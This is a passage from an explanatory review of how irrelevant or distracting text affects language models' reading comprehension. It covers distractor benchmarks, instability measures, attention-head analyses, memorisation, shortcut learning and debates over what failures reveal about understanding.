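Rewarding the evidence added only about two points for each model. The gain did not extend reliably to *MuSiQue*, where two of the three models did slightly worse with this reward than without it. The researchers also generated the training distractors by the same procedure as those for the reasoning tests, so some of the improvement may be specific to that procedure, as with ADDSENT.

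### Steady averages that hide changed answers

All the scores so far are averages, and an average can stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose a tester asks a model each of four questions many times, with and without irrelevant text in the prompt.

| Question | Correct without the text (%) | Correct with the text (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | −50 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 0 |
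| C | 30 | 80 | +50 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The average accuracy is 60% in both cases, although the model now usually fails question A and usually answers C correctly.

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) looked for such changes in eight models by placing about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before each question. Each word was a random string of three to eight letters, so the text contained no facts and nothing that resembled an answer. The method therefore tests for oversensitivity.

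If Δ<sub>i</sub> is the change in the model's chance of answering question *i* correctly, the instability over *N* questions is the average size of the change, whatever its direction:

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

In the example, this is (50 + 0 + 50 + 0)/4, or 25 points. The researchers also calculated the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of the questions.

Random variation alone would make both measures positive. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly and a tester runs it 20 times in each condition, the two scores will differ by about 12.5 points on average even if the added text has no effect. Zhang and colleagues ran each question 20 times without added text and twice with each of ten different texts. They estimated the effect of random variation from the runs without added text and subtracted it. This reduced GPT-5.5's instability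 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, from 4.6 points to 2.4.

The table gives the corrected results on MMLU-Pro. The models ran without step-by-step reasoning, or with as little as their settings allow.

| Model | Accuracy without added text (%) | Average change | Instability | Loss on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
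| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1's average did not change, but its accuracy fell by 19.7 points on the worst tenth of the questions. Some averages changed on the three other benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on a test of factual recall, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on a set of graduate-level science questions.

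GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are among the newest models tested in these studies. GPT-5.5 was more stable than GPT-5.4 on three of the four benchmarks, so results for one model may not hold for its successor or for models released after these studies.

The made-up words affected different questions in different models. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00. Randomness does not explain this, because when the researchers split each model's runs in half, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73. Amiraz and colleagues, however, used passages that resembled the question and found that the same passages tended to distract different models, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.76. The two studies measure different things, but the contrast resembles the 2017 results, when ADDSENT's sentences misled several systems and ADDANY's gibberish worked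 best on the network it was built against.

Most of the new errors also had little to do with reading. A language model compared some of GPT-5.4's right and wrong answers on the MMLU-Pro questions that the added text had made harder. It classified 62% of the errors as calculation slips and only 6% as answers to the wrong problem, so a model can fail this test without treating the irrelevant text as evidence.

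Letting the models reason first helped. An instruction to reason step by step cut GPT-4.1's loss on the worst tenth of MMLU-Pro from 19.7 points to 6.4. Even a little reasoning made GPT-5.4 much more stable, although more reasoning did not remove the problem. *Lost in the Noise* instead links longer reasoning to lower accuracy, but it does not show that the extra reasoning did any harm. It found that distractors closer to the question led to both longer reasoning and more errors, and a harder prompt could cause both. Zhang and colleagues changed the amount of reasoning directly, which is better evidence about its effect, though they used meaningless text rather than plausible distractors.

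### What irrelevant text does inside a model

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined how an unrelated sentence in the prompt weakens a correct answer inside the network. They studied base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The main experiments used four such models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral.

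One of their examples is the prompt "The capital of Germany is", which the model should continue with "Berlin". The table shows how adding a sentence before this prompt changes the logit for "Berlin", which is the score the model gives the word before converting its scores into probabilities.

| Added sentence | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
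| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

If the scores of all other words stay the same, a change of −1.1 divides the odds of "Berlin" by about three (*e*<sup>1.1</sup> ≈ 3.0), and a change of −2.3 divides them by about ten. The longer sentence about computers lowered the score of "Berlin" almost as much as the false statement about Munich did.

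The researchers traced part of this damage to attention heads, the components of the network that carry information from one word's position to another. They gave each head *h* a score over *N* examples:

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_h^{(i)} \max\!\big(0,\; D_h^{(i,\text{without})} - D_h^{(i,\text{with})}\big)$$

Here *a*<sub>h</sub> is the share of the head's attention that goes to the irrelevant text, and *D*<sub>h</sub> is the head's direct contribution to the score of the correct answer, with or without that text. If 40% of a head's attention goes to the irrelevant text and its contribution falls from 2.0 to 1.5 when that text is added, the example adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the sum.

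In the highest-scoring heads, some of the attention moved from the question to the added text. These heads then promoted words related to that text, such as "computers", but this did not directly lower the score for "Berlin". That score fell mainly because the heads carried less information from the question. Other heads, which attend to text that could answer the question, mostly did not attend to the irrelevant sentence. So irrelevant text can disturb one part of a network even when it has little effect on another.

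To test whether the high-scoring heads caused errors, Kukreja and colleagues blocked about ten of them, roughly 1% of each model's heads, from attending to the context. They chose the heads using simple factual statements, then tested the change on four other tasks, including the arithmetic problems of Shi and colleagues and HotpotQA. On average, this restored 57% of the lost accuracy. For example, if distractors had lowered accuracy from 60% to 50%, it would have recovered to 55.7%. This is good evidence that these heads contribute to the errors, because the researchers changed them directly rather than relying on a correlation. However, the method cannot distinguish relevant from irrelevant text, and the researchers did not test it on larger models or on ones trained to follow instructions.

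### Remembering an answer or reading it

A model distracted by irrelevant text may still answer correctly from memory. To separate remembered answers from those read in the prompt, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, used nanochat, a family of small models trained entirely on public data, about 97 million educational web pages.

The researchers looked for the answer to each question in Natural Questions and SQuAD in three steps:

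1. A search program retrieved the 100 training documents that best matched the question.
2. A second program kept those that contained the reference answer word for word.
3. A language model read the text around each match and judged whether it answered the question.

The training data contained the answers to 66.2% of the Natural Questions and 70.9% of the SQuAD questions. A model with 1.9 billion parameters, given no passage, correctly answered only 0.8% of the remaining Natural Questions and 1.5% of the remaining SQuAD questions, so it can't have memorized many of the answers.

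Another version of this model answered SQuAD questions with their original passages. A language model judged 74.0% of its answers correct when the training data contained the answer and 68.0% when it did not. Without a passage, the model correctly answered only 16.9% of the questions whose answers were in the training data. It must therefore have taken most of its answers from the passage, although it may still have used shortcuts to find them.

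Gu and colleagues conclude from the six-point gap that memory and reading complement each other. The gap could also arise because the two groups of questions differ. A long or oddly phrased answer is less likely to appear word for word in the training data and may be harder to extract from a passage. This could help explain why the gap was 13 points when they required an exact match.

The same model also did worse with distractors, even though both its training data and its prompt contained the answer. On Natural Questions, it answered 49.2% correctly with only the answer passage. This fell to 44.7% with one distractor between that passage and the question, and to 37.8% with four. The longer prompt might explain the drop, since the researchers did not compare the distractors with neutral text of the same length. These models are very small, and larger ones may combine memorized facts with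 the prompt differently.

### Stray instructions

Irrelevant text can also contain instructions, such as "Output as JSON" in an email that the user wants translated. Such instructions test a different ability, because a model that obeys one has understood it but failed to treat it as part of the text. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, hid three of them in each reference text of their benchmark, DistractionIF. A model passed a test only if it did the user's task, ignored all three hidden instructions and kept the right format. Without step-by-step reasoning, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, passed 66.0% of the tests, and the largest, with 235 billion, passed 37.6%. Reasoning lowered the scores of the smaller Qwen3 models, up to about 32 billion parameters, but raised the scores of three that activate only part of the network for each word. The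 researchers could not separate the effect of this design from that of size. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro generally did better, though neither was fully reliable. The decline with size was found in one family of models and concerns which instructions a model follows, so it is not evidence that larger models are worse at ignoring irrelevant facts.

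## What a failure under attack shows about understanding

Jia and Liang doubted that the systems of 2017 had "true language understanding", and presented their test partly as a way to find out. The step from a low score to that conclusion takes an argument:

1. The altered example is valid, so the reference answer is still correct.
2. A reader who understood the passage and the question would give that answer.
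3. The system gives a different one.
4. Therefore the system's correct answer to the original question did not rest on understanding.

In the Super Bowl example, only the third step, BiDAF's switch from "John Elway" to "Jeff Dean", is a plain observation, and each of the other steps can fail.

### Readers make mistakes too

Validity is well supported for ADDSENT, since Jia and Liang found only one doubtful distractor in 100 failures. It is less secure for many reworded questions and for benchmarks with faulty labels. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) points out that annotators often disagree because a question allows more than one reasonable judgement, a problem that better checking cannot remove. Even a perfectly careful person will therefore sometimes differ from the majority answer, and would score 0% on a test made up of only those questions.

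The premise about readers is also too strong if "would" means "always would". People lost 3.4 points of F1 when Jia and Liang added a randomly chosen distractor, so a fair comparison needs measured human scores. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the habit of judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability "anthropofabulation".

A failure is therefore evidence about the system rather than proof. Let *U* be the hypothesis that the system understands the question and *S* the hypothesis that it matches words. Then

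$$\frac{P(S \mid \text{failure})}{P(U \mid \text{failure})} = \frac{P(\text{failure} \mid S)}{P(\text{failure} \mid U)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(U)}$$

Suppose a reader who understands fails on 5% of altered questions and a word matcher fails on 50%. One failure multiplies the odds that a system is a word matcher by 10, while one correct answer divides them by only 1.9. If the questions are independent, five failures in ten multiply the odds by about 4,000, but two failures in ten lower them slightly. A single striking mistake, such as "Jeff Dean", is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and much weaker than a high failure rate.

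This calculation allows for only two kinds of system. It leaves out systems that understand part of the question and systems that understand the question but cannot show it under the test's conditions.

### Defining comprehension before testing it

In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argue that designers of reading tests pick questions because they seem difficult, without first deciding what a reader should learn from the passage. Such questions can miss most of a passage's content, especially facts so obvious that nobody thinks to ask about them.

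Their alternative is a "template of understanding", a list of questions that a reader of a certain kind of text should be able to answer. For stories, the template covers where things are, what happens and in what order, how one event causes another, and why characters act as they do. In one of their examples, a dog named Rover runs outside, feels the rain and runs back in. A reader should know three things that the story doesn't state outright: Rover is in the house at the end, it is still raining, and he went in because dogs generally dislike getting wet.

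Dunietz and colleagues tried the idea on two stories from RACE, the set of English exams that Si and colleagues later altered. They wrote 201 multiple-choice questions and grouped those that asked for the same information in different ways. In one story, a man gets a ride home from Mr. Green by pretending to direct him to a hotel. One question asks what happened when the two drove together, and its variant asks how the man's directions turned out. The wrong options often used words that appear in the passage near words from the question.

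They gave the test to XLNet, a language model that scored 81.75% on RACE itself, and to two colleagues.

| Scoring | Chance (%) | XLNet (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each question separately | 15 | 37 | 96 |
| All versions of a question must be right | 4 | 20 | 93 |

XLNet got both versions of a question right 20% of the time, only slightly more than the roughly 14% (0.37²) expected if its answers to the two had been unrelated. But the sample is small, and the wrong options were designed to attract a system that matches words. The result is good evidence that a model could score high on RACE without understanding the content in the template, but weaker evidence about how much of that content XLNet understood.

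By this standard, ADDSENT tests a small part of comprehension. The Super Bowl question requires a reader to connect an age, a game and a person, and BiDAF's answer shows that it did not connect them reliably. The distractor does not test whether BiDAF could have worked out who won the game or why a record mattered.

This makes it hard to treat understanding as all or nothing. If understanding a question meant answering every valid version of it correctly, the crowdworkers would fail too. Their errors were mostly random slips, while the systems' errors almost all came from the added sentence, but this difference supports only the more specific claim that the systems lacked a particular ability that people have.

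Treating understanding as a matter of degree allows such claims. BiDAF usually gave a date for "when" and a person for "who", so it used some of the question's meaning, but it often ignored which person or game the question named. Picard, one of the parsers in *Dr.Spider*, handled small edits that changed a question's meaning well, but did badly when equivalent columns replaced the one it needed. Calling either system able or unable to understand would hide this pattern. The argument should therefore conclude only that the system's original answer did not depend reliably on the distinction that the alteration tested.

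### Competence and performance

Even this narrower conclusion assumes that the test gave the system a fair chance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, so they may drop toys because they control their hands poorly.

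Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, mostly using studies of image classification.

- Give the machine human limits. When researchers made networks view pictures through a model of the retina, the changes needed to turn a cat into a dog for the networks also made it look more like a dog to people.
- Give people the machine's limits. Some networks label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People who had to choose from the same kind of labels agreed with the networks more often than chance.
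- Adapt the task to each. People recognise an object in a small piece of a picture until the piece shrinks past a certain point, when their accuracy collapses. Networks showed the same sudden collapse once researchers used pieces chosen for networks instead of people.

A difference that remains after such adjustments is more likely to reflect a missing ability. Firestone's example is a task in which the viewer decides whether two simple shapes are the same. Nine image networks scored at or near chance, although they chose between the same two answers as people. On one version, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million.

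The 2017 comparison meets these standards fairly well. People and systems worked from the same altered paragraphs, and both had to copy their answers from the text. The tests of SQLova are less fair, because people had access to the table's cells and the parser normally did not. In the study that deleted words from questions one at a time, people and DrQA both had to answer the shortened questions. People did much worse than on the full questions, while DrQA's answers stayed the same, so being required to answer does not explain the difference.

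Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, extend the argument to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, which avoids assuming that a model has knowledge in the human sense. One of their cases is sentences with several nested clauses, where a verb must agree with a distant subject. An earlier study had found that people outperformed language models on these sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen (2023) put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

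Too little computation can also limit performance. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model that processes a sentence repeatedly before it answers. In one sentence, someone puts glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds the model preferred "jars" as the missing word, and after more rounds it preferred "glow sticks". Its parameters had not changed, so the early mistake did not prove that it lacked the ability. The same reasoning applies to GPT-4.1. When it reasoned step by step, the drop in performance caused by meaningless text shrank by about two-thirds on the worst-affected questions.

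The objection can be taken too far. If a defender could blame any failure on an unspecified limit, no result could count as evidence that a system lacks an ability. The defender should therefore name a limit that a tester can remove, and the system should fail less often without it. For example, BiDAF might have failed because it had never seen a distractor during training. Jia and Liang retrained it with distractors, but it still failed against ADDSENTMOD, a slightly different attack.

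### Does the test measure the ability it names?

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it claims to measure. Valid individual examples do not guarantee this. HotpotQA, for example, would be a poor measure of combining facts if most of its questions required only one fact, even if every reference answer were correct.

Altered tests can have the same problem. Millière and Rathkopf discuss puzzles in which a model sees "ABC" change to "ABE" and must change "MNO" in the same way. Language models matched average human performance on such puzzles, but did worse when Lewis and Mitchell (2024) shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell saw this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues, who had reported the original success, accepted the scores but replied that the shuffled version also requires counting positions in an unfamiliar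 alphabet, which language models do badly without tools.

Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it is conceptually independent of the ability being tested, so the same demand can be auxiliary to one ability and part of another. Counting letters is plausibly independent of analogy. But noticing that a sentence is about Champ Bowl XXXIV, when the question asks about Super Bowl XXXIII, is part of reading comprehension on almost any definition. Failing ADDSENT is therefore stronger evidence of a lack of understanding than failing a test that puts 10,000 tokens of made-up words before an arithmetic problem.

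That second kind of test is more informative about how stable a score is. In their 2026 study of made-up words, Zhang and colleagues also asked three language models to flag ambiguous questions. Ambiguity was unrelated to how much the added text changed a model's accuracy, so badly worded questions are unlikely to be the main cause of these changes. Accuracy changed somewhat more on questions that a model had answered inconsistently without the added text, with a correlation of 0.21 when the researchers measured the two on separate runs.

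Some of the changes were improvements. Among the MMLU-Pro questions that GPT-5.4 answered better with the made-up words, 21.1% of the errors that disappeared had been answers to the wrong problem. The made-up words were random letters, so they could not have clarified the questions. Some correct answers on a benchmark must therefore depend on how a close decision happened to turn out, and a single such answer or failure is poor evidence of whether a model understands.

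### Why training favours shortcuts

The argument's last step, from the failure to the earlier success, also assumes that the system used the same method on both versions of the question. It may have had more than one method. Millière and Rathkopf cite networks that had already developed a general method for a form of addition while memorised answers still interfered with it. A distractor might likewise trigger word matching in a system that could also have read the passage properly. How systems learn shortcuts helps show which explanation is more likely.

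Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, built pairs of questions from SQuAD. In one pair, the question asks who was named the most influential music girl, and the passage says Beyoncé was "rated as the most powerful female musician". The hard version also mentions a woman named Lisa, so a reader has to recognise the paraphrase. The shortcut version leaves out the sentence about Lisa, so a system can choose the only person mentioned. A second set tested word matching between the question and the passage. The researchers checked 80 examples by hand and judged 76 answerable.

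The first experiment varied the share of shortcut questions in the training data. BiDAF scored 69 F1 on the hard questions of the first type after training only on hard questions, and 55 when 90% of its training questions had shortcuts. The total number of training questions stayed the same, so the second version of BiDAF trained on about 630 hard questions instead of 6,306. Some of the drop may come from having fewer hard questions to learn from.

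Next, the researchers trained BERT separately on questions with shortcuts and questions without them. It reached 90 F1 on its training questions after 250 steps with shortcuts and 350 without. They also hid parts of BERT's last layer from the component that chooses the answer. With shortcuts, 96 units were enough to reach 91 F1, while the questions without shortcuts took 384. The shortcut was quicker to learn and needed less of the network's output, though the second experiment limited only the last layer.

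Finally, they followed networks during training on a mixture. Scores on shortcut questions rose first. When only 10% of the questions had shortcuts, BiDAF's gap between the two kinds peaked at 27 points and then narrowed to 24. When 90% did, its score on shortcut questions stayed at about 85 and its score on hard ones barely improved. The training objective suggests why. If a share *s* of the questions have shortcuts, the average error is

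$$L = s\,L_{\text{shortcut}} + (1-s)\,L_{\text{hard}}$$

With *s* at 0.9, a network that has learned the shortcut has removed most of the error. The hard questions have only a tenth of the weight, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better method, especially one that might disturb already correct answers.

These results make the last step more plausible for the systems of 2017, because many SQuAD questions had shortcuts and training on them did little to make the systems learn anything else. But BiDAF could learn to recognise many paraphrases when its training required this, so its failure in 2017 is better evidence of what it had learned from SQuAD than of what such a network could learn. Firestone describes a parallel in vision, where networks that classified objects by texture began to use shape after training on pictures in which texture was no longer a reliable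 cue.

### Citing the 2017 result for later systems

A failure is also specific to the system tested and the time of the test. Jia and Liang tested systems that predate BERT, but Bowman complains that researchers keep citing the result as if it described current systems. His main example is an award-winning 2020 paper by Linzen, which cites the result to support a claim that "current deep learning systems" behave in ways "unpredictable and inconsistent with that of humans" on unfamiliar kinds of input.

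Bowman compares the best of the 2017 systems on ordinary SQuAD with two later ones, using F1 scores from another study.

| System | Year | Ordinary questions | ADDSENT | ADDONESENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT, smaller version | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet, smaller version | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Scores under ADDSENT rose from about 39 to 69 out of 100 in two years. Yeh and Chen had reported only 51.0 for the smaller BERT, so scores clearly improved, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

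He found a similar delay in research on models' weaknesses in general. Of ten randomly chosen 2021 conference papers that analysed pre-trained models, none studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. The median gap between a model's release and the analysis was almost three years. The choice of model can reverse a conclusion. On a small test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, scored 96%.

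Bowman thinks understating what systems can do is harmful as well as inaccurate. A company that sees a system working well has little reason to trust researchers who insist it understands nothing, and may ignore their warnings about bias. Underestimates also make it harder to prepare for more capable systems. He therefore asks anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the current best, and whether the tester set out to trick that model or a similar one. The last point matters for datasets that contain only one model's failures, such as those in *Beat the AI*.

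Bowman's criticism of the citations is convincing, but his own table doesn't support dropping the 2017 result. XLNet still lost 12 points under ADDONESENT, where people had lost 3.4, so a weaker form of the same fault probably survived, although Bowman writes that there is no reason to expect later failures to resemble the earlier ones in size or kind. He also credits the study with prompting "much-needed analysis". The result remains the clearest demonstration that systems with high benchmark scores can fail on questions that people still answer. Better models don't make this point out of date, because it concerns what benchmark scores can prove. A writer can cite the study for this point and use newer tests for claims about newer models.

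### Passing a known attack

We should interpret success with the same caution. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a student who gets the right answers in an exam by cheating, without knowing the material. The nearest equivalent for a question-answering system is training on the attack, which seems to have taught both BiDAF and RoBERTa new shortcuts.

Public tests make this harder to rule out. Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, say that reusable evaluation needs public challenge sets and consider the lack of them a major concern. But once a set is public, developers can deliberately train on it, or it may be included in a language model's training text unintentionally. Jia and Liang released their data in 2017, so a high ADDSENT score for a recent language model could partly reflect exposure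 to the test.

Dismissing every improvement as a trick would be equally wrong. Millière and Rathkopf warn against assuming that a machine lacks an ability just because it uses a different method from people. A general procedure for addition counts as competence even if no person adds that way, whereas a table of memorised sums does not, because it is useless for a new sum. By the same standard, a system that learned from distractors to check every name and date against the question would have gained a real reading skill. A tester can look for this skill by changing the form of the attack and by adding some sentences that do contain the answer.
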